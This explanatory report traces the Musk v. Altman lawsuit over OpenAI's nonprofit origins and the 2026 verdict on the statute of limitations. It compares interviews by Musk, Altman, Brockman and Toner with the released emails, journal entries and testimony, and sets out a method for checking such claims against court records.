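# Checking what AI lab leaders said in interviews against the Musk v. OpenAI court record

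## The lawsuit and the documents it made public

*Musk v. Altman* is the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, accused the artificial intelligence company OpenAI and two of its founders of turning a charity he had funded into a business. Musk first sued in February 2024. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and he lost on 18 May. During the litigation, the parties and the court made many private records public, including emails among the founders going back to 2015, text messages and pages of a personal journal, along with sworn testimony. The same people had spent years giving interviews about OpenAI's origins, its nonprofit mission and its attitude to safety. Readers can now often check those interviews against what the speakers wrote at the time.

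### OpenAI and the people in the case

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with eleven co-founders, and Musk and Sam Altman co-chaired its board. After the verdict, TIME (2026) wrote that the founders had feared that Google would build powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Greg Brockman, whose journal is in the court record, had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. He took the same post at OpenAI and later became its president. Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead the research and stayed until 2024. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote most of the early emails. Musk left the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

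Shivon Zilis, an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, advised OpenAI in its early years and later sat on its board. She is also the mother of four of Musk's children. Mira Murati and Helen Toner also matter as witnesses to OpenAI's later history because of their roles in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. Murati, the chief technology officer, stood in for him as interim chief executive. Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was one of the directors who voted him out.

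Much of the dispute is about OpenAI's changes of legal form. A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out profits, which makes it hard to raise money from investors. By 2017 the founders were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise funds and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public (2026); Musk wanted control, and the others disagreed. In March 2019, a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI set up a capped-profit arm, a company that limited investors' returns and was governed by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars that summer.

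OpenAI took its present form in October 2025, when it turned its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The founders had discussed something similar in 2017 under the name "B-corp". The change removed the limit on returns, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft holds about 27 percent. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the change made it possible for OpenAI to list its shares on a stock exchange.

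### From the first complaint to the verdict

On 29 February 2024, Musk sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, alleging that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety and the public good. He dropped that suit in June and revived it in August, according to Teslarati, a site that follows Musk's companies. He filed the new complaint on 5 August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, with a longer list of claims that included racketeering. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took the case. Musk later added Microsoft as a defendant, alleging that it had knowingly helped OpenAI break its obligations.

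The many counts rested on one legal idea, the charitable trust, in which property is given for a charitable purpose and the holder must by law use it for that purpose. If Musk's donations created such a trust, OpenAI's leaders were not free to build a business on them as they liked, but if he gave the money to a nonprofit without conditions, he had much weaker grounds for complaint. Musk cited what the founders had written to him and each other. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised him any such conditions.

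The judge first weighed that dispute when Musk asked, in November 2024, for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quoted her as writing that the founders' emails were "highly suggestive", but that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up". She also pointed to signs that Musk had once thought of making OpenAI a for-profit business himself. Still, she thought the public interest was serious enough to offer a trial on the central claim that autumn.

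OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of bad-faith tactics meant to slow it down. In May the judge threw out several of his claims, including false advertising, but kept fraud and unjust enrichment. OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court grants only when the two sides have no real dispute of fact. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). In a written order in the middle of the month, she trimmed the claims against Microsoft and sent the rest to trial in April. Musk's side could fairly call this a win, though she had found only that he had enough evidence to go to trial, not that he was right.

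Reports differ on how much Musk donated. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running index of the outlet's coverage, lists his donations as $45 million in its entry for 7 January and $38 million in its entry for 16 January. PBS and UPI used the lower figure when they reported the verdict.

Two days before jury selection, Musk dropped his fraud claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, a volunteer-style summary of the case. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman and Brockman had gained something it would be unfair to let them keep. Both are equitable claims, which a federal judge normally decides alone, though the judge may seat an advisory jury whose verdict is not binding. Gonzalez Rogers seated nine advisory jurors on 27 April and indicated that she expected to follow their verdict. Had Musk won, a second phase would have dealt with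 remedies. He wanted the 2025 reorganisation undone, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and a sum that press reports put anywhere from $134 billion to $180 billion, which by then he was asking the court to direct to OpenAI's charity.

The trial never reached its second phase. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict. They "didn't make it past the first question on the verdict form", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That question concerned the statute of limitations, which sets how long a person may wait before suing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gave the period here as three years. Three years before the federal complaint was August 2021. The jurors concluded that Musk had enough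 information to sue years earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026), so his claims came too late. The claim against Microsoft failed with them.

The judge immediately adopted the result. UPI quoted her as saying the court would "accept the jury's findings as its own", and Goldman cites her remark that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported them.

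No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders made Musk a binding promise, or broke one. Musk complained on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality", and he was right about the scope of the verdict. He also repeated his accusation, writing that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but the trial did not decide that. The verdict does not prove OpenAI's version of its founding either, because it was a ruling on a time limit, which the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls "a statement about timing, not purpose".

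Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The Decoder (2026) used the word "appeals" in its headline, but its text reports only the announcement. Press coverage up to December 2026 does not establish whether he has filed, or what written orders followed the judge's ruling from the bench. The lack of news proves little either way, because the thirty days a losing party ordinarily has to appeal begin only after a final judgment on every claim, and Gonzalez Rogers had split this case, which also included OpenAI's countersuit, into parts. An appeal would be hard to win, because the jury decided a question of fact and appeals courts seldom disturb findings of fact.

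### How the papers came out

Most of the documents became public through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. The lawyers receive these under a confidentiality order, and the public sees only what someone later files with the court or shows at trial. A document filed or shown this way is called an exhibit and has a number. Discovery also includes depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial while a court reporter records every word. If a party files something in secret, the court may later release it, which is called unsealing. Federal courts in the western states require strong reasons to keep secret the evidence on which a case may be decided, so a request for summary judgment tends to make many documents public.

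OpenAI released the first documents without any court asking for them. On 5 March 2024, five days after Musk filed the state suit, it published a post on its website titled "OpenAI and Elon Musk", by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others, with a few old emails attached. OpenAI chose the emails, blacked out parts of them, and used them to argue that Musk had known of and supported the plan to raise money through a for-profit company. The emails were written at the time of the events they describe, and Musk was a party to them and could have disputed their wording. But a reader of the post alone could not tell what OpenAI had left out.

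Musk's lawyers released the next selection in November 2024, when they filed an expanded complaint in the federal case with dozens of emails as exhibits, running from the first proposals of 2015 to the break of 2018. They used the emails to argue that the founders had promised a nonprofit, and the exhibits were among the material before the judge when she called the emails suggestive. Some of the messages also appear in OpenAI's selection, but the two sides cut them differently. On 13 December, while Musk's request for an injunction was pending, OpenAI replied with a longer post called "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". It gave a timeline and added more emails and text messages, mostly from the 2017 negotiations.

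During 2025 the two sides fought over what further evidence they could get, as entries in Law360's index show. In August a magistrate judge, a junior judge who handles disputes before trial, barred OpenAI for the time being from seeking evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company. In September OpenAI had to produce planning documents for its restructuring. In October Musk's lawyers won permission to use Federal Express to send Murati a summons to testify, after process servers had tried eleven times to hand it to her. Later that month the lawyers failed to open contempt proceedings against a co-founder who had limited what he would say in a second deposition. Gonzalez Rogers then told him to "exercise more restraint" in contesting orders.

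Parts of the depositions began to become public that autumn, as lawyers attached them to motions. Sutskever's, taken on 1 October 2025, became public in November and drew wide attention for its account of Altman's dismissal. That month Musk's side also filed messages from February 2023 in which Altman asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk in public. Witnesses in a deposition only answer the questions that one side's lawyers think useful, years after the events, and whoever files the testimony then chooses which extracts to include.

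In January 2026 the court made its largest release of documents before the trial. Both sides had filed their best evidence under seal for summary judgment, and the court unsealed much of it, including passages from Brockman's journal. Brockman wrote the journal only for himself, unlike the emails, so it is hard to suspect him of posing for a future reader. The release led authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York to demand the whole journal. In February OpenAI told the judge there that handing it over would be a "severe invasion of privacy". Later that month the parties to Musk's case filed briefs on what the jury should be allowed to see about Altman's dismissal, AI safety and the approvals that state attorneys general had given to the restructuring.

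The trial came last. Musk testified from 28 to 30 April, Murati appeared by recorded deposition on 6 May, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified on 11 May. The exhibits released during the trial ranged from the founding emails of 2015 to receipts for Tesla cars and Musk's correspondence with the video game designers Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima. The testimony is the best material in the case for checking an interview, because the other side could cross-examine each witness on the spot with the witness's own emails. WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* estimates that Altman and Brockman each lost tens of hours of work, if not hundreds, to depositions, preparation and attendance.

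### Where to find them

The authoritative copy of any filing is on the court's docket, the numbered list of everything filed in a case. The federal case is number 4:24-cv-04722, and anyone with an account can read its docket on PACER, the federal courts' online record system, which charges by the page. CourtListener, a free site run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has copies of many of the same filings. Trial transcripts appear on PACER about ninety days after the court reporter files them; until then, readers have to buy them or read them at the courthouse. The 2024 state suit has a separate docket at San Francisco Superior Court.

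Some filings are easier to reach elsewhere. OpenAI hosts several on its own site, such as OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), alongside its two posts of 2024. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation, reproduces others, including the response on remedies that OpenAI (2026) filed on 10 April, shortly before the trial. Members of the web forum LessWrong typed up the emails of November 2024 in date order. Their transcript is the most convenient way to read the emails through, but quotations should still be checked against the exhibit. Summaries need more care. AI Law Wiki is useful for the order of events at trial, but it dates the first lawsuit to February 2023, a year early, and that error matters because Musk lost the case for suing too late.

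## What Musk, OpenAI's leaders and their critics said in interviews

Seven interviews contain most of the statements about OpenAI's founding and conduct that can be checked against the court record. Greg Brockman gave the first in April 2019. Sam Altman and Elon Musk gave four more in 2023, all before Musk sued and before the founders' emails were published. Altman's second long interview, in March 2024, and Helen Toner's, in May 2024, came after the lawsuit began.

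The records of these interviews vary in quality, which matters because a single word can change what a document would have to show to confirm or contradict a claim. People transcribed Musk's and Altman's later conversations with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Software transcribed Brockman's and Toner's interviews, and it turned "ChatGPT" into "Chatchy PT". The quotations from Musk's interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson come from press reports.

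### Musk: a charity built to be the opposite of Google

Musk outlined his account before he gave any of his three interviews. In February 2023, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI began as an open-source nonprofit, "which is why I named it 'Open' AI", and that its purpose was to be "a counterweight to Google" (Fortune, 2023). Anyone may inspect, copy and reuse open-source code.

Musk told the longer story to Carlson, then a Fox News host, in an interview that UnHerd (2023) says aired on Monday 17 April 2023. He said he had been friends with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and used to stay at his house, where they would talk about the dangers of AI. Futurism quoted him as saying that Page wanted "digital superintelligence, basically a digital god", as soon as possible. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, which Musk said "controlled, like, three-quarters of all AI talent".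 Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had changed a "unipolar world" into "sort of a bipolar world". Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reports that he also used the interview to announce his own chatbot, which would compete with OpenAI's.

A month later, on 16 May, Musk spoke to David Faber of the business channel CNBC. "I am the reason OpenAI exists," he said, as quoted in InvestorPlace's *What Does Elon Musk Really Think About AI?* He said he had kept urging Page to be careful, and Page had been "quite cavalier about it". Fortune (2023) reported that the "last straw" was Page calling him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours his own species. Explaining OpenAI's design, Musk said he had asked himself "What's the opposite of Google" and chosen "an open-source nonprofit", because Google was "closed-source, for-profit" and the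 profit motive could be "potentially dangerous". CNBC (2023) published its own transcript, labelled unofficial, which is the better source for quoting the interview at length.

The fullest version is the one he gave that autumn. Fridman (2023), in *Elon Musk*, released the conversation on 9 November, just after Musk's company xAI had launched its chatbot, Grok. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he calls himself "oddly the prime mover behind OpenAI". Google at the time had "probably two thirds of all AI researchers in the world" and "basically infinite money and compute", and the man in charge "did not care about safety". Musk described a struggle with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to recruit Ilya Sutskever, who wavered between staying at Google and leaving before he agreed to join OpenAI. Musk called that hire "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful", and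 said it ended his friendship with Page. He also said he had provided "all of the funding in the beginning". Then he reached his complaint:

- On the name: "the open in open AI is supposed to mean open source".
- On what followed: OpenAI was now "a closed source for maximum profit", which was "not good karma".

The argument is stronger than the grumbling tone suggests. Musk thought Google was dangerous because it combined secrecy, a profit motive and a leader indifferent to safety, and employed most of the field's talent. OpenAI was supposed to differ on every count. If that was its purpose, then closing the code and taking investors' money recreated what OpenAI was founded to oppose, rather than just changing its methods, and did so using donated money and staff who had joined a charity.

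Musk told this story consistently for a year before he had a lawsuit to support, so his lawyers did not invent it. But by April 2023 he was planning a competitor, which gave him a motive to say that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Some details also changed. He credited DeepMind with three-quarters of AI talent in April, and Google with two-thirds of AI researchers in November. He told Fridman that he favoured open source "perhaps with a slight time delay" of around six months, which is a softer position than the name "Open" might suggest. His answer to Fridman also went straight from the founding to the present, omitting 2017 and 2018, when the founders argued over a for-profit company and he left.

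### OpenAI's leaders: a new structure for the same mission

Altman and Brockman wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and they came to think that no charity could pay for it.

Brockman's episode of Fridman's podcast, *Greg Brockman* (2019), appeared on 3 April 2019, weeks after OpenAI announced the capped-profit arm. He described the founding without naming Google or Musk. He said the group spent a whole dinner in July 2015 discussing whether it was "too late to start a lab", because so many of the best researchers already worked for large companies. They concluded that it "wasn't obviously impossible". He said they began to see "two years ago", which would be 2017, that building AGI would require raising "way more money than we can as a nonprofit", by which he meant "many billions of dollars". He said they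 looked at every legal structure they could find, and none was quite right.

Much of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Greg Brockman* is about how OpenAI would keep to its purpose once it had investors. Brockman's answer was the charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI had spent about a year drafting. He said the nonprofit's board governed the company, which had a "fiduciary duty to the charter", a legal obligation of the kind that directors usually owe to shareholders. He insisted that OpenAI did not need to win. "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity," he said, and if another group with the same aim was ahead, "we're not going to try to leapfrog." OpenAI would help that group instead, he said, because a competitive race creates "huge amounts of pressure to get rid of safety".

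Brockman made that specific commitment while OpenAI was looking for investors. When it announced the new company, OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. Brockman had to persuade investors that they could earn a return, and also persuade researchers who had joined a nonprofit that little had changed.

Altman gave much the same explanation four years later, by which time OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and begun charging for a subscription. In early February 2023 he told Forbes that "capitalism is awesome", though he also said that no single company should own AI and hoard its benefits, according to Fortune (2023). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2023), released on 25 March, he said OpenAI had learned early that it would need "far more capital than we were able to raise as a nonprofit". When pressed on the decision, he said, "We had tried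 and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit." He said the company needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". He recalled someone saying at the time that in a nonprofit "not enough will happen" and in a for-profit "too much will happen", almost word for word what Brockman had told Fridman in 2019.

Brockman and Altman made slightly different claims about money, though. Brockman said OpenAI expected to need more than any charity could raise, while Altman said it had tried to raise the money and failed. A forecast could be based on just a conversation or a spreadsheet, but a failed attempt should have left donors who declined or pledges that were never paid.

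On safety, Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that competitors would get ahead and "take shortcuts we're not going to take". He said the cap on returns helped because it left OpenAI without the "incentive to capture unlimited value", and added in passing that the nonprofit was "still fully in charge". He granted part of Musk's complaint about openness, calling GPT-4 "closed in some sense", but argued that OpenAI gave the public more access to its models than Google would have done. Altman and Musk were quarrelling publicly at the time. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023) had reported the insult the day before, along with a claim that Musk was furious about ChatGPT's success. Altman spoke more gently about Musk on the podcast, saying that he was "really stressed about AGI safety" and that "some other motivations" were probably involved.

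Altman was a defendant when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2024), on 18 March 2024. Musk had sued less than three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had responded by posting old emails and then by calling his claims "incoherent" and "frivolous" in a court filing (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*). When Fridman asked what Musk was really criticising, Altman said he did not know and offered a history instead.

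Sam Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*) that the founders had expected to run a research lab, "before we had any idea we were going to productize at all". When they found that they needed much more capital, they asked, "How do we patch the structure?" He said that repeated patches had made the structure "look eyebrow-raising, to say the least", but that the founders had made "reasonable decisions at each point along the way". He would strongly advise any start-up against beginning as a nonprofit and adding a for-profit arm later, and said that the founders would also have begun as a for-profit if they had known what was coming. This is close to a statement against interest, because Altman is accused of abandoning a charity and here concedes that the charitable form was, in hindsight, a mistake.

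Altman was blunt about Musk's departure. When Fridman suggested that OpenAI had chosen to part ways with Musk, Altman corrected him: "Elon chose to part ways." He said Musk "thought OpenAI was going to fail" and wanted "total control to turn it around". According to Altman, Musk had at various times wanted either "a for-profit company that he could have control of" or a merger with Tesla, and left when the others refused. Altman was more careful when asked about Tesla. He recalled Musk proposing that OpenAI "get acquired by Tesla", with Tesla in full control, and was "pretty sure that's what it was". OpenAI had published emails on the subject on its website two weeks earlier, so he may well have refreshed his memory by reading them. In December that year, OpenAI (2024) made the charge more strongly in its written timeline, stating that Musk "demanded majority equity, absolute control, and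 to be CEO" in the autumn of 2017.

Altman also defined "open" in a way Musk would not accept. He said he would now "pick a different name" for OpenAI, but that the important kind of openness was putting powerful tools "in the hands of people for free, as a public good". He said OpenAI should open-source "some stuff and not other stuff". He doubted that Musk cared much about the question because, he said, Grok had been closed until people pointed out the hypocrisy.

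The strongest version of the leaders' case is that Musk has mistaken nonprofit status and published code, which were early guesses about how to achieve OpenAI's mission, for the mission itself. OpenAI promised that AGI would benefit everyone, and they argue that it could not keep that promise without enough money to build AGI. In their account, the structure changed to save the mission, and Musk had no principled objection to a for-profit OpenAI as long as he controlled it.

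Brockman returned to the subject in *Greg Brockman*, an episode of the business podcast The Knowledge Project. According to its summary, the episode covers "the real reason OpenAI had to abandon its pure nonprofit structure". The summary also mentions GPT-5, so he must have spoken after the summer of 2025, but the episode page doesn't give a date or show whether he had already testified. It is safer to compare the court record with the earlier interviews, which he and Altman certainly gave before they were cross-examined.

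### The critics: a board without the facts

Toner's account covers a later period and complicates both founders' stories. She appeared on The TED AI Show, a podcast hosted by Bilawal Sidhu, on 28 May 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* noted that she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, had criticised OpenAI's governance in The Economist two days earlier. Sutskever had resigned that month, and Jan Leike, who also worked on long-term safety, had left too.

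Toner said the nonprofit board's job was to make sure that the public mission came before profits and investors' interests. She said Altman had made that job "really difficult" for years by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board".

In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she gives four examples:

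- When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nobody had told the board in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."
- Altman did not tell the board that he "owned the OpenAI startup fund", an investment fund carrying the company's name, while he claimed to be "an independent board member with no financial interest".
- More than once he gave the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company, so that they could not judge how well those processes worked.
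- After she co-wrote a research paper that he disliked, he "started lying to other board members" to get her removed.

The paper appeared to criticise OpenAI and favour its competitor Anthropic. Toner said the press had made too much of the episode, which happened in late October 2023, when the directors were already discussing Altman's dismissal. She gave more weight to conversations that month with two executives. She said they told the board they could not trust Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots to support this, but had since tried to play it down. The four directors who voted him out had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

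Toner conceded that Altman could always give an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single incident. Her case therefore rests on the pattern, and someone who checks the examples one at a time might find each of them arguable and still miss her point. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* still checks the interview claim by claim, because that is the only way to compare it with documents.

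Toner had her own reasons to speak. She had voted to dismiss Altman, a decision that was reversed within days, and had left the board soon afterwards. Sidhu said on air that the coverage had made her look like a technology pessimist or a power-seeker. Toner also works on AI policy, and her experience at OpenAI supported the programme's theme that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. She knew the board's business at first hand, but she also repeated press reports about Altman's earlier jobs.

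Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, sent a reply that Sidhu read out at the end of the episode. Taylor wrote that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that the old board's decision was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", nor on the pace of development or the company's finances. He added that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. The reply did not address any of Toner's four examples. It also conflicts with her account less than it appears to, because she said that the board could not rely on what Altman told it, about safety or anything else, not that it fired him over an unsafe product. Sidhu made the stronger claim in his introduction, that OpenAI had drifted from its mission into "shipping new products at an astronomical pace".

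If Toner is right, Altman's assurance that the nonprofit was in charge was true of the legal documents but of little else, because directors cannot overrule a chief executive on matters they have not heard about. Musk's remedy, a pure nonprofit with published code, would not have helped much, because its chief executive could still mislead the board.

### The claims that documents can test

All the speakers accepted that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a duty to the public, and that this duty should come before profit. Altman also said in 2023 that he and Musk agreed on "the magnitude of the downside of AGI". The speakers disagreed mostly about what particular people wanted, knew or disclosed at particular times, which emails, notes and sworn testimony can help establish.

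1. Musk said that the founders created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Brockman's version, in which large companies employed most of the best researchers, is compatible with this, though he did not name Google.
2. Musk said that "open" meant open source. Altman said that the openness that mattered was free or cheap access to the tools.
3. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm because it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit. Altman alone said that it had "tried and failed".
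4. Altman said that the founders had no thought of selling products when they began. Musk's complaint is about where OpenAI ended up, and it does not depend on an early plan to make money.
5. Altman said that Musk himself wanted a for-profit OpenAI under his control, or a merger with Tesla. This is the sharpest conflict with Musk's account, in which others turned the charity to profit.
6. Altman said that Musk chose to leave, believing that OpenAI would fail.
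7. Brockman said that OpenAI would help a safety-minded competitor that was ahead and would not try to overtake it, and Altman said that it would not take shortcuts. Sidhu described a company that had joined the race.
8. Altman said that the nonprofit was fully in charge. Toner agreed that this was the design and denied that it worked.
9. Toner said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes.
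10. Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the startup fund.
11. Toner said that Altman lied to other directors in order to remove her. Taylor's reply neither admitted nor denied it.

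## How to check an interview claim against a court document

Anyone checking an interview claim first has to work out what evidence would support or contradict it, because an email on the same subject may do neither. For example, Altman said that OpenAI had "tried and failed" to raise enough money as a nonprofit. The founders wrote many messages about fundraising. Some are relevant to whether they tried, others to whether they failed, and many to neither.

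Historians who compare spoken memories with written records first check whether a document is genuine and complete. To decide whether to believe it, they then ask whether the writer was in a position to know the truth and had any reason to distort it. They usually give the most weight to accounts written closest to the event, because people who describe an event years later tend to fit it to how things turned out. When Musk and Altman gave their interviews in 2023, the events they described were five to eight years old and the two men were becoming business rivals.

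### From the remark to the right document

The check starts with the speaker's exact words and their date, taken from a recording or a full transcript. If a summary leaves out "pretty sure" from Altman's account of the Tesla proposal, readers will take an uncertain recollection as a definite claim.

The next step is to split the remark into parts that a document could confirm or refute. "Tried and failed" contains at least three claims: that OpenAI asked donors for money, that they gave less than it needed, and that this was why the founders turned to a for-profit company. Each claim needs its own check, because Altman could easily be right about the fundraising but wrong about the reason. Letters to donors would show whether OpenAI asked, and budgets and tax filings would show whether the gifts fell short. The founders' motive is harder to establish, and only what they wrote at the time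 comes close to settling it.

The next step is to look for the documents closest in time to the event. The Verge (2026) kept a numbered list of the trial exhibits as they came out, including a June 2015 exchange in which Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk. Its reporters put an asterisk beside the exhibits they thought most important, but they were judging news value, and an unmarked exhibit from the week of the event may be better evidence than a marked one from a different year.

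Dates are worth checking too. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* says Altman forwarded Musk a term sheet, which outlined the terms for the for-profit arm, on 31 August 2017. The judge's January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), dates it 31 August 2018. In August 2017 Musk was co-chairing the board and negotiating over a for-profit company. By August 2018 he had been off the board for six months, so the wrong year would change what the term sheet shows about him.

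### Establishing the text

Copies of the same document can differ. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a long email about who would control the planned company. Musk's lawyers filed it in November 2024 as Exhibit 13. In that copy the two men write that they were "considering making our final commitment given the non-solicit agreement" when they realised they had made a mistake. In the copy that OpenAI put on its website that December, the phrase ends with "(even the non-solicit agreement)".

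A non-solicit agreement is a promise not to recruit an organisation's staff away from it. The word "given" makes the agreement part of the background to the decision, while "even" makes it one of the things Sutskever and Brockman were ready to accept, so they sound closer to giving in.

The most likely explanation is a copying error, since "given" and "(even" look alike on a scanned page, though this doesn't account for the closing bracket. The original electronic file would settle this. Without it, the exhibit is the safer text, because OpenAI's copy has another fault. It gives the same time, 2:17 p.m. on 20 September, for all three replies to the email, two from Musk and one from Altman. In the exhibit, Musk's second reply came at 3:08 p.m. and Altman's at 9:17 the next morning. The judge also dated Altman's reply to the following day. The timing matters because Musk's side treated that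 reply, in which Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, as an assurance. The assurance is harder to explain away if Altman had a night to think about it. The two versions also list different recipients.

It can be hard to tell who is speaking in text messages. OpenAI's post includes an exchange of 4 September 2017 between Zilis and Brockman about the size of Musk's stake, and OpenAI credits the key line to Zilis. Only the colour of the speech bubbles identifies the speakers, blue for Brockman and grey for Zilis, and a typed transcript of the same exchange attributes the line to Brockman. Anyone quoting either of them on what Musk demanded should check the image of the messages.

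Testimony needs the same care. Musk finished testifying on 30 April 2026, but live audio began only on 4 May, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), so the first public versions of his answers came from reporters in the room. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." The Verge's live update, *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), has the same sentence without "strict". The difference matters little here, but the official transcript is the version to quote.

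### Author, context and result

Once the text is settled, the next step is to establish who wrote it, for whom and why. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the jury hear about xAI because Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". Altman and Brockman had incentives too, as leaders of the company he was suing. The judge also described Zilis as a "conduit between Musk and OpenAI", so many of the messages about what one founder thought are Zilis's account of a conversation, written for a particular reader.

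It helps to read the whole thread before relying on a line from it. Musk's lawyers told the court that in 2017 he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", and the judge's order makes the same point. A day after the order, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed a longer extract from the notes of that call. In it, Musk wants to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a "B-corp or C-corp" (a C-corp is an ordinary American company). He adds that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. The lawyers' quotation was genuine, but Musk had used the words to describe a new for-profit company. OpenAI also chose where its extracts would start and stop, so its version needs checking against the exhibit too.

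A second source helps only if it is independent, so ten newspapers that quote the same exhibit count as one source. Similarly, Altman's memory of the Tesla proposal adds little to the emails that OpenAI had just published.

The last step is to give each part of the claim its own result. "Supported" and "contradicted" both require a document that bears directly on the point. "Incomplete" fits a statement that is true but leaves out something that changes its meaning, as with the philanthropic endeavour. A claim is "untestable" when no public document bears on it. A missing document rarely contradicts a claim, because not everything the parties exchanged became public. A speaker whose claim is contradicted may have misremembered rather than lied.

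### What each kind of document can prove

The list below ranks kinds of document roughly from strongest to weakest as evidence of what people wanted, knew or disclosed at the time. For sums of money and legal forms, corporate records rank first.

| Document | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Email or text message | What one person told another, and when | Whether the writer meant it |
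| Private journal | What the writer was thinking that day | What other people were thinking |
| Corporate record, such as a tax filing | Payments, dates and legal form | Motives |
| Trial testimony | What a witness will maintain under cross-examination | Exact words from years before |
| Deposition | What a witness accepts under oath | Anything the lawyers did not ask about |
| Judge's order | What the court decided and what the parties agree on | The exact wording of exhibits |
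| Complaint or lawyer's brief | What one side argues or concedes | Facts in dispute |

In a deposition, the lawyers' questions often contain more information than the answers, but only the answers are evidence, so a claim in a question counts only once the witness has agreed to it. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, Musk's lawyer mentions a "52-page memo" to OpenAI's independent directors in a question. Sutskever's "Yes" just before that question confirms only that he had put two screenshots in the memo.

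Trial testimony ranks above a deposition because a lawyer can cross-examine the witness at trial and use the deposition against them. On 30 April, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt suggested that Musk's evidence about the 2018 term sheet differed from his earlier sworn testimony, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When two sworn accounts differ, the checker can't use the oath to choose between them and has to go back to the documents.

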